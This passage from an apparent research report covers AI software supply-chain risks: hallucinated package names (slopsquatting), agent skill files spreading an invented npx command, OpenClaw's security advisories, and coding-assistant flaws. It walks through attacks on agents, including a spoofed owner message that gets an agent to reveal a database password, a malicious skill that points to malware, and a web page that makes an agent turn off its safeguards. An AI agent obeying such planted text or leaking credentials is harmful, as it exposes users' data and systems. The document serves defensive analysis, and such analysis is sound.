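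Bar Lanyado, a security researcher then at Vulcan Cyber, described this attack in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (June 2023). Lanyado asked ChatGPT 428 common programming questions, and more than 120 of the answers recommended at least one package that nobody had published. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of those names, `arangodb`, on npm, and ChatGPT recommended it to a simulated victim who asked a similar question.

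For the follow-up *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado uploaded an empty Python package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept suggesting. It got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, after adjusting for automatic scanners, and the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project included it. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news summary, gives a lower count of more than 15,000 and adds that it isn't clear whether the downloads came from generated code. That doubt is reasonable because `huggingface-cli` is also a real command that comes with the package `huggingface_hub`, so someone who knew the command could easily have guessed the wrong package name without a model's help.

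The word "slopsquatting" combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with "squatting", which means taking a name before its natural owner does. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, suggested it in April 2025 in a conversation about the logs in which registries record failed requests. Those logs list the missing packages that people try to install, so they would help a registry spot hallucinated names, but they would be just as useful to an attacker who obtained them.

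### The 2024 baseline

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of hallucinated package names. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which anyone can download. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The tested models generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

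It is hard to tell from a program which packages it needs. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name in the registry. For example, programs import Beautiful Soup, a tool for reading web pages, as `bs4`, but its package is called `beautifulsoup4`. The researchers therefore collected install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output, and asked each model which packages its code needed and which it would recommend for the task. They then compared the names with lists from the two registries.

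Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones, and together the models invented 205,474 distinct names. Lanyado had reported higher rates, 22% and 24%, for two of the same commercial models, probably in part because that work measured the share of answers with any invented package, not the share of all packages named.

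An attacker needs names that models invent repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. An attacker can therefore rerun prompts to filter out names that don't recur. However, the test repeated the prompts word for word, and a victim would phrase the question differently. Also, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

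Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of an existing package's name, while 48.6% differed by six or more. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Almost none came from packages that had once existed and then disappeared.

Popular accounts claim more about the origin of these names than the study can support. *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas's article for the security company Aikido, says that 38% are blends of two real names, 13% are typing variants and 51% are pure fabrications, which adds up to 102%. The 38% seems to be the share of names that differ from a real one by three to five characters, which doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

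### Five models from 2026

Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier results because Churilov rechecked the package names, this time against the live registries.

To check whether a package exists, the software looks up its name in each registry's data in two different ways, then repeats both lookups at least 12 hours later. It counts the name as missing only if all four lookups fail to find it. If the package exists, the software compares its creation date with the time of the model's answer. A package created after the answer still counts as invented, because it didn't exist when the model named it.

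Earlier versions of the paper relied on package lists from 2025 and counted some correct import names as invented packages. Correcting these and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth and cut the list of names that all five models invent from 127 to 104.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
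| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

Churilov concludes that these models hallucinate package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024, the best of which had a rate of 3.6%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, now does as well as the others. The small differences between the two years don't show whether models have improved, because the studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models to list packages, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. Asking for packages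 directly may well produce more invented names than asking for code.

The change of method may also help explain why Python now does worse than JavaScript, when the reverse was true in 2024. Churilov removed import names that belong to real packages, but used a list of only about 1,157 such names. Those missing from the list still count as hallucinations, which affects only Python's results.

The rates could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. Stronger models have come out since April. None of the five models could look anything up during the test, whereas a coding agent often can.

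Small models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that they invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named across the test. People run models of this size on their own computers, so the rates seen in 2024 haven't disappeared. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the research to Rust, whose packages are called crates, and describes an automatic tool that varies its prompts to make models invent more names, a technique an attacker could also use.

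The 104 shared names are the most worrying part of Churilov's results. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented, but about 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each model received every prompt only once but mentioned each shared name about five times on average, so these names don't depend on the exact wording of a question. The 2024 test couldn't show this because it repeated the same prompts.

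Churilov suggests that models may learn informal package names from tutorials and forum posts, since they all train on similar collections of public text. Models may also extend a naming convention too far, as in the OpenTelemetry example. In either case, correcting one company's model would leave the others unchanged. A single registration could reach users of several companies' models, which is good evidence for the shared-weakness view.

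### What happened to the invented names

A mistake allowed Churilov to study whether attackers use these names. On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day, Churilov accidentally put them in a public repository, where they stayed until November 7. The other 2,178 invented names had never been public, so comparing the two groups could show whether publication attracts registrations.

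Publishing the names had no visible effect on whether people registered them. Within about six months, people had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each. A stricter comparison, with unpublished names that four of the five models invent, found no registrations among 87 published names and two among 101 unpublished ones. But the study could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. The list may also have had few readers, since the archived copy had 20 downloads and one other user had copied the repository.

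One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so anywhere from one to 23 of the 25 could be malicious, and the 1% isn't a rate of attack. The study also has no comparison group of plausible names that models don't invent. Both registries grow quickly, and a developer may give a legitimate package the same sensible name that a model would guess.

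Churilov also found that at least 23 names the models suggested had hosted malware before the test, until the registries removed it. Thirteen were on npm, which has put placeholders under those names so that attackers can't simply register them again. The other ten were on PyPI. The attackers didn't necessarily get these names from a model. Many may have been counting on people's typing errors, and a name that people easily type by mistake may also be one that a model easily produces.

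The same uncertainty affects the cases that security companies report. Durnas describes `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package whose name shortens that of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The malicious package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February, even though npm had taken it over. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is already happening but says nobody can prove what the attackers intended. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, says slopsquatting played a special role in an earlier npm campaign that stole developers' passwords and keys.

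Researchers also register suspicious packages to test companies' defences. According to OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, people seeking bug bounties were behind 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to a major public database from October 2024 to January 2025. The number of malicious packages is therefore a poor measure of criminal attacks, and an even poorer measure of how many package names came from models.

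### How one invented name spread

The invented package name with the clearest known history is `react-codeshift`. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced it to a single commit on October 17, 2025. The commit added 47 model-written "agent skills", files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two used the name, and there was no sign that anyone had reviewed the skills.

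The skills contained instructions for agents to update older code with a command that began `npx react-codeshift`. `npx` downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. The model had apparently blended the names of two real tools for this kind of work, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

Other users then copied the files. About 100 copies kept the original folder structure, and one person put the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Somebody translated it into Japanese, and somebody else replaced `npx` with a similar tool but kept the package name. By January 14, 2026, 237 repositories contained the package name. Eriksen registered it that day to keep attackers from taking it.

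Eriksen's empty package got about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal because scanners and mirror sites download every new package. Downloads of an unused package usually then drop to zero, but this one got between one and four a day over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files. That seems likely, although a download by a person who copied the command from a file would look the same in the statistics.

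In this feedback loop on the reading route, one model invented a name, people published its output, and other agents apparently acted on it. Even a model that never invented a package could have tried to install `react-codeshift`, because the instruction was in a file in its context. Hallucination rates therefore don't capture all of the risk, since one invented name in a file that agents trust can lead to many attempted installations. Such files can spread widely. *ai vs package management*, a presentation from the Swedish university KTH, reports that ClawHub, a registry for agent skills that launched in January 2026, already had more than 58,800 skills and 1.2 million downloads.

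It isn't known whether the name has also spread through training data. The commit is too recent to be in The Stack v3. A later crawl could collect it, although near-duplicate filters would probably remove most of the copies.

People also make this kind of mistake without AI. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes a real database tool whose documentation told users to run a package that nobody had registered. AI increases the volume of such mistakes and adds automated readers that may follow the instructions without checking them.

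### The August 2026 npm campaign

In early August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious packages on npm within about two days. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* made this look like the first mass use of hallucinated names. Counts range from 789 packages in Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) to 993 in CloudSEK's *txtbook a supply chain heist rehearsed in public*. Loading one of the packages ran its code, which downloaded further malware for Windows, Mac or Linux.

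There is very little evidence that the names came from a model. OpenSourceMalware says only that they "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it doesn't identify a model or prompt that produces them. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) describes names that combine a few recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl", with other words. It says the attacker seems to have automated the creation of packages and accounts, which doesn't require a language model.

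CloudSEK has a better explanation. It found that the names match the private packages of one company, the Russian financial group T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff. "Bnpl" stands for "buy now, pay later", a service T-Bank offers. OpenSourceMalware itself found in the malware addresses at tcsbank.ru, a domain that belonged to the bank under an older name.

This points to dependency confusion, an attack that became widely known in 2021. A company keeps private packages in its own registry but gets others from npm. If its tools check both places and prefer the higher version number, an attacker can publish an npm package with the same name as a private one and a higher version number, and the company's computers may install it instead. Many of the August packages had version numbers beginning with 35, which would fit this purpose.

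An earlier campaign supports the same reading. SafeDep (2026) reported 164 malicious npm packages that two accounts published on May 27, nearly all as version 99.99.99. Their names were so close to those of internal services at a cloud provider and a financial company that SafeDep thinks the attacker had studied both. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) also describes packages named after real organisations' internal packages. OpenSourceMalware believes the August campaign may have grown out of this earlier campaign.

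A model could in principle connect the two kinds of attack. If private package names had leaked into its training data, it might suggest them to an attacker or to the company's own developers. Researchers could test this by giving models ordinary programming requests and counting how many of the August names appear. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype describes such a test. Without one, the campaign is evidence that attackers can register hundreds of names cheaply, but not that they are collecting names from models.

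### Defences

Looking up every package before installing it doesn't protect against a hallucinated name once an attacker has registered it, because the package then exists and passes the check. Before registration, the lookup correctly finds nothing, but the installation would have failed anyway. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) calls this "the illusion of verification" and points out that an attacker can also add convincing documentation and a fake project page.

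Checking a package name against the registry is more useful when someone writes the name down than when someone installs the package. If whoever wrote the 47 skills had looked up `react-codeshift` in October 2025, they would have found no such package, and the name wouldn't have spread. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names even earlier, as the model writes them. Any such tool depends on its list of real packages. A fresh copy of the registry will include whatever attackers have registered. A list of well-known packages is safer, but it also blocks legitimate new ones.

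Registries can make some names unavailable, as npm does with those under the `@opentelemetry/` prefix. Microsoft's .NET registry also reserves prefixes, and Lanyado found that this made many invented names there useless to attackers. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, but when its security team reviewed Churilov's earlier list, 41 of the Python names could still be registered under the existing rules.

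Blocking the 104 shared names that Churilov found would be worthwhile, because it would cover about two fifths of the five models' mentions of invented packages. Nobody could reserve all 205,474 names from the 2024 study, and new models would invent others. Some registries also reject names that are too close to existing ones, which could block the 54 shared names that differ by only one character from a registered package. Those 54 account for more than half of the mentions in the shared set. Durnas argues that such rules don't help against invented names because they may resemble nothing in particular, and many of them don't. A strict rule would also reject many legitimate names, because the two registries already hold about five million.

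Some package managers can also impose a waiting period, refusing any release less than, say, a week old, which gives scanners and other users time to find malware. PyPI deals with most malware reports within hours, but someone has to report the package first. Waiting works best against attacks that need quick results, and a slopsquatter can wait because models may go on suggesting the name for months. The attacker could publish an empty package, let it age, and add the malware later, so the waiting period has to apply to each new version as well as to the package. It then also delays urgent security fixes, unless the user exempts them.

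Developers can also change the models. Spracklen and colleagues tried three methods on two open models:

| Invented share of packages | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Model checks its own answer | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Prompt includes relevant real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning was the best way to reduce hallucinated package names, but it made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Self-checking helped DeepSeek more than CodeLlama because CodeLlama tended to classify nearly every package as valid, including those it had just hallucinated.

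Supplying real packages in the prompt doesn't have this drawback. In the 2026 test of eight smaller models, it cut the share of invented package names from 24.7% to 11.5%, while several methods that change how a model selects its next token raised the share, in one case to 32.3%. Spracklen and colleagues drew their suggestions from the 20,000 most popular Python packages, so a newly registered malicious package would be unlikely to appear among them. The model can still ignore these suggestions, however.

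Churilov discusses a newer training method that aims to remove invented package names from a model with less damage to its other abilities. The method checks the registry to label each name as real or invented. If an attacker registers an invented name before the training, the method labels it as real, and the training then leaves the name alone or even reinforces it. At the registration rate Churilov measured, few labels would be wrong, but an attacker could choose to register the names that models suggest most often.

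## How insecure software exposes the AI agents that use it

A malicious package gets the permissions of whoever installs it. When a coding agent installs it, those permissions can include access to a developer's files, passwords and online accounts. A legitimate package with a vulnerability can be just as dangerous, because an attacker who takes control of it can often reach whatever the agent can.

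An agent also chooses its next action based on the text in its context, and some of that text comes from strangers. IBM lists three properties that security researchers call a "lethal trifecta" when one system combines them: access to private data, contact with untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A customer-service agent needs all three to answer an email about a late parcel. Removing one makes data theft much harder. Without untrusted content, for example, an outsider can't address the model. But the list mainly concerns data theft, and an agent that can't send information out can still delete a shop's orders.

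An unsupervised agent may also work so fast that it finishes the whole task before anyone sees that it was unexpectedly asked for a password. A developer who saw the same request might have stopped to ask a colleague about it.

### One compromise, step by step

Suppose the owner of the small shop instructs an agent through a chat service. The agent can edit the website and look up customers. A connector passes chat messages to the agent and has a list of people the agent should obey. The connector is flawed because it checks this list against the sender's display name, which anyone can change.

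Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, divide an attack on an agent into six stages. An attack on the shop could go through them like this:

1. Initial access: a stranger adopts the owner's display name and sends a message, which the connector accepts.
2. Context manipulation: the message enters the model's context as though the owner had written it.
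3. Execution: the agent follows the message and uses its ordinary tools to open the website's settings.
4. Credential access: the settings contain the password for the customer database, and the agent includes it in its reply.
5. Privilege escalation: the stranger logs in to the database directly, where the agent's own restrictions don't apply.
6. Impact: the stranger copies every customer's orders.

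Only the first stage of the attack depends on the flaw in the connector. After that, the agent uses permissions that the owner gave it for good reasons, so a filter that checks its actions detects nothing unusual. The attack would also work without the flaw if the agent read the same request in a hostile web page or skill file and obeyed it.

In an ordinary chat program, the same flaw would only put a misleading name on a message, and nothing would happen unless a person believed the name and acted on it.

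### OpenClaw's advisories

The flaw in this example appears in 13 advisories about OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Georgia Tech researchers used to illustrate how AI authorship goes undetected. OpenClaw runs on a user's computer and connects a model to files, commands, a browser and 15 messaging services. It first came out in November 2025 under another name. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026 by the part of the system each one affects.

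| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks connections and passes messages between the other parts | 121 |
| Messaging connectors | Receive messages from services such as Slack and Telegram | 119 |
| Command filter | Decides which commands the agent may run | 77 |
| Tool interface | Turns the model's decisions into actions | 69 |
| Container boundary | Separates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer | 39 |
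| Plugins and skills | Add abilities that other people wrote | 28 |
| Model's context | Holds everything the model reads | 11 |
| Other parts | | 6 |

Only 11 advisories concern the model's context, where prompt injection happens. Most of the others describe mistakes that any server program could contain. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reached a similar result in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* which draws on 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. They found 59 types of weakness, mostly in access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. Users and developers reported these weaknesses, and the researchers did not confirm that they were exploitable.

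The connectors show how such mistakes get through testing. The Telegram connector accepted usernames as well as permanent account numbers, even though someone else can claim a username after its owner gives it up. OpenClaw's tests checked that a listed username got through, and they passed. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the username check and reversing the test, which now passes only if the connector blocks the message. As with `find_orders`, the original test had confirmed only that the feature worked for honest users.

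Suwansathit and colleagues blame the repetition on the project's structure, which gave each connector its own identity check. They argue that one shared check, audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws. A model that wrote several of the connectors could also have repeated its own mistake, but that is speculation.

Several modest flaws can combine into a serious one. The flaws described in three OpenClaw advisories, each rated moderate or high, together let an outsider run commands on the user's computer without logging in. A team that ranked them separately could easily put off fixing one of them.

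Some attacks on OpenClaw need no programming flaw. The `yahoofinance` skill on the ClawHub registry listed an extra program as a requirement for getting stock data. The agent passed the installation instructions to the user, and the program was malware. OpenClaw gives a skill's text the same trust as the user's own instructions, and its command filter didn't block the malware because the user ran it. The skill's text contained only directions to the malware, so a scanner would have found no malicious code in it.

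Counts of OpenClaw's advisories range from IBM's 255 to the 470 above, largely because they come from different dates. The counts also depend on how many people were looking for flaws. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories in 17 days, while OpenClaw was becoming one of the most popular projects on GitHub. An obscure agent could have as many flaws but no advisories. No similar handwritten agent exists for comparison, so the total isn't evidence that AI authorship made OpenClaw less secure.

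Georgia Tech could confirm AI authorship in only about 20 cases, though it is suspected in many more. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, centres his development work on AI agents, according to the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. AI therefore probably wrote much of OpenClaw's code, but that doesn't establish who or what wrote the flawed lines.

*ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, repeats reports that more than 500,000 copies of OpenClaw were reachable from the internet and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. That is about 3%, if both counts are right.

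### Flaws in coding assistants

Commercial coding assistants have had serious flaws too, and some affected several competing products at once. In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed GhostApproval, a flaw in six assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q Developer. Attackers can exploit it with a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. A malicious project can include a link that looks like a harmless settings file but leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer. When asking for permission to make the edit, several of the assistants show only the harmless name, so a developer who approves it unknowingly lets the agent change the sensitive file.

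*GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged it but had not released a fix by publication. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, arguing that users who trust a folder and approve an edit are responsible for the decision. That argument is weak when the approval message hides which file will change.

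Plugin4Shell, a flaw made public in September, affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Users can pin a plugin, which tells the agent to accept only one exact version, identified by a fingerprint of its contents. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that the owner of a plugin's repository could still replace the pinned version with malicious code, without the user clicking anything. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* describes flaws in these agents as an immediate risk to businesses.

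A third group of flaws involves the browsers built into five AI coding tools, including Cursor, Codex and Claude Desktop. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that a malicious web page could steal passwords, open local files and cause an agent to turn off its own safeguards.

It is unknown whether AI wrote the flawed code in any of these products. Competing companies could have made the same mistakes because they copied each other's features or relied on the same old conventions for files and links. These cases therefore support only part of the shared-weakness view. One attack can work against several products, but not necessarily because they share a model. Switching an assistant to a different model wouldn't fix a misleading approval message, because the fault is in the software around the model.

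AI authorship is better established in an earlier case. In August 2025, according to The Register, Georgia Tech researchers definitively linked Claude Code to a flaw in how the x402 development kit handles input. Programs, including AI agents, use x402 to pay for online services. This is a clear example of the dependency route because an AI tool helped write a vulnerable component that other AI systems could use.

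Attackers also tamper with the tools themselves. In October 2026, Cursor disclosed that malicious versions of the Claude Code extension had tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way to return later, on developers' computers. The company first estimated that up to 5,000 users could have been affected (Maguire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Affects Up to 5,000 Cursor Users*). It is unknown whether AI wrote the malicious code, but that matters less here because somebody planted it on purpose.

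### Faster and cheaper attacks

The harm from a flaw also depends on how soon an attacker finds it. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, attackers combine software made for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

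According to the NCSC, these attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, and their tools give them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. An attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. One Reddit post that Akhond and colleagues analysed described an OpenClaw setup with an exposed gateway and passwords stored as plain text, which such a search would turn up.

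A simple model shows why speed makes every ordinary flaw more expensive. Suppose attackers examine a shop at random times, r times a year on average, and find a certain flaw whenever they look. If the shop takes T years to repair it, the chance that an attacker gets there first is

P(found before repair) = 1 − e^(−rT)

Suppose attackers used to look at the shop's software once every five years on average, and the shop takes 30 days to repair a flaw. The chance that they look before the repair is finished is about 1.6%. If cheap AI tools increase their visits to two a year, the chance rises to about 15%, even though the flaw is the same. The shop would have to make the repair in three days to bring the chance back down to 1.6%. These figures are invented, but in this model, keeping the risk the same when attackers visit ten times as often always requires repairs ten times as fast.

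For now, defenders can easily detect the tools' attacks because the tools make a lot of noise on a network, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Mozilla's account of the same technology is more hopeful, but few defenders have staff like Mozilla's.

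A week later the NCSC gave more urgent advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after a December test in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the exercise contained no planted flaw, and that the NCSC wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. The test result is consistent with the November post, because the post described what attackers were already doing with cheap tools, while the test showed what stronger models can do.

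### How much of this is new

These are largely old supply-chain problems, meaning attacks through the components and tools a program depends on. Attackers were publishing malicious packages and abusing symbolic links long before coding agents existed. Most of OpenClaw's advisories concern familiar mistakes, and fixing its connectors mainly involved deleting unsafe code. The NCSC thinks established security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

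The biggest change is that text can now start an attack. Fraudsters have always sent people false instructions, so Suwansathit and colleagues overstate slightly when they argue that context manipulation has no equivalent in traditional descriptions of computer intrusions. But a fraudster has to persuade each person separately, and people who have been fooled may warn others. An agent reads whatever text it encounters during its task, and an attacker can try hundreds of wordings on a private copy of the same agent before sending one.

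When agents act autonomously, people have fewer chances to notice a problem. It used to take a developer to choose, install and run a vulnerable package, but an agent can now do all three within one task. Approval messages in coding assistants are supposed to restore some of those chances, so GhostApproval matters more than an ordinary display error.

Shared models make attacks easier to reuse. Ghanem notes that the same hostile input can work on models descended from a common base, and that buying from a second vendor may not help much if both vendors trained on the same public data. This is a problem for a common defence, in which another model screens what the agent reads, because the screening model may miss the same attacks that fool the agent. Ghanem proposes measuring shared blind spots by dividing how often a checker misses the flaws of the model it checks by how often it misses comparable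 flaws from elsewhere. The same ratio would work for a screening model. If it missed 30% of the hidden instructions that fool the agent but only 10% of other hidden instructions, the ratio would be 3.

More software means more repair work. Over 12 days in the second half of February 2026, people filed 150 new advisories against OpenClaw while its developers were still merging fixes for the first 73. Somebody also has to check each new connector or skill, and `react-codeshift` shows that files for agents can spread to hundreds of repositories unchecked.

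### Isolation, permissions and pinned versions

Isolation means running an agent where it can't reach the rest of the computer, usually in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. If a malicious link points to a file outside the container, the agent can't overwrite that file. But a container doesn't protect the passwords inside it, and it can have flaws of its own. Two of the 39 OpenClaw advisories about the container boundary are critical. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw never enforced the isolation itself, so the strength of the isolation depended on how each user had configured the container software.

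Narrow permissions limit the damage after an attack succeeds. Suppose the shop's database restricts the order-lookup tool to the rows of the customer who has logged in. `find_orders` would still be vulnerable, but the quotation-mark trick would return only orders the customer could see anyway. This works because the database enforces the limit, whatever the model does. OpenClaw's command filter was a weaker limit because it compared the text of each command with a list of permitted ones, and attackers could write a command in ways that made the filter misidentify it.

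Users on Reddit recommend both measures, along with monitoring, human approval and restricting network access. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of this advice, then grouped and counted them, but didn't test how many attacks each would stop.

Pinning a dependency to an exact version protects against a malicious update. A Cursor user who had pinned an earlier, clean version of the Claude Code extension would not have received the malicious versions automatically, as long as the editor respected the pin. But Plugin4Shell, a flaw found by the security company AIR, defeated pinning in four agents. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* says that no plugin marketplace can fix the flaw, so users have to update the agent itself.

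Like a lock file, a pin also blocks fixes, and users can only decide to change it if they know there is a reason. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the developers of OpenCode, another coding agent, fixed a critical flaw without telling users about the danger. The flaw let attackers run code on a user's machine. Anyone who had pinned the old version to stay safe would have had no warning that it was vulnerable. It is unknown whether AI wrote the flawed code.

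## Whether models learn insecure habits from public code

Updating a flawed package doesn't change what a model has already learned from it. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* traces models' insecure code to their pretraining data, and several other papers assume the same. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because companies rarely publish the data used to train their best models, and outsiders can't retrain those models without the insecure code. Researchers have had to rely on case histories, small models and indirect experiments. All of these concern what a model learns from one corpus, not what happens over repeated generations of training.

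### A flaw that spread by copying

The best-documented case is a path traversal flaw, which lets visitors to a website read files outside its public folder. Suppose the small shop keeps its web pages in `/shop/public` and sends them out with this JavaScript code:

```javascript
const name = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const file = path.join("/shop/public", name);
response.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
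```

A visitor who asks for `/prices.html` gets `/shop/public/prices.html`. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", and `path.join` follows them, so a visitor who asks for `/../passwords.txt` gets `/shop/passwords.txt`. The shop can stop this by refusing any request that contains two dots in a row.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced this pattern to a snippet posted on GitHub in 2010. Commenters warned in 2012, 2014 and 2018 that it was vulnerable, and twice another developer replied that it was safe. By 2015 the code was in documentation maintained by Mozilla's developer community, where the flaw remained until 2022. It also reached Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has had more than 758,000 views, and several programming courses taught it.

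People who tested the code usually couldn't reproduce the problem because browsers and the download tool curl normally remove the dots from an address before sending it. An attacker can use a tool that leaves the dots in.

The researchers searched GitHub for keywords typical of the pattern and found 40,546 projects. They ran the programs that static analysis flagged and attacked them automatically, succeeding in 1,756 cases. The true number is higher, because GitHub limits search results and many programs failed to start. Only 63 of the 464 projects that received a full report fixed the flaw, so the next crawler will still find most of the copies.

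The researchers then asked eight chatbots, including different modes of Copilot, to write a file server without third-party libraries. They repeated each request ten times per chatbot and tried to exploit the resulting code.

| Request | Vulnerable answers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 |
| Follow-up: make it secure | 42 |
| Write a secure file server | 56 |

Asking for security helped more as a follow-up than at the start, perhaps because the chatbot then had specific code to examine. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never wrote a secure version. Both are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

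Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the copies had contaminated the models. That is likely, but the experiment can't establish it. Joining a folder to a file name is the obvious way to write a file server, and a programmer who had never seen the 2010 snippet might well do the same. The researchers checked whether the models' answers were exploitable but didn't check how closely they matched the public copies. They also ruled out third-party libraries, so the models couldn't use packages that might have handled the dots safely.

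### Training with and without the flawed code

A better test is to train the same model twice, once with the flawed code and once without it. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quality In, Quality Out*, using 4.4 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack. The static analysis tool Semgrep flagged 5.0% of them. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on the full set and another on the set without the flagged functions. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the output from the copy trained on the full set and 2.16% from the other. The two copies were about equally good at writing working code.

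This is the strongest evidence that models pick up bad habits from public code, though 582 of the study's 686 Semgrep rules concern security and the rest cover matters such as maintainability and performance. Semgrep was used both to choose what to remove and to score the results, so a flaw it can't recognise could be just as common in the second copy's output as in the first's. The remaining 2.16% probably comes at least partly from pretraining, since DeepSeek-Coder was trained on 2 trillion tokens before the experiment began.

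The first copy produced flagged functions about 1.17 times as often as they appeared in its fine-tuning data. This ratio is close to the 1.2 in the earlier hypothetical example of unsafe queries, but it does not isolate amplification, because the model may have learned some of its flaws in pretraining.

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a similar experiment on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, an older code model, one on about 110,000 Python functions and the other on the same set without the 6% that a security scanner flagged. They gave each copy five tasks, but most of the answers were too broken to judge. The copies clearly differed on only one task, looking up a user in a database. The copy trained on all the functions pasted the username into the query, as `find_orders` does. The other copy used placeholders, but its code repeated the same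 condition over and over and would have needed repairs to run. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

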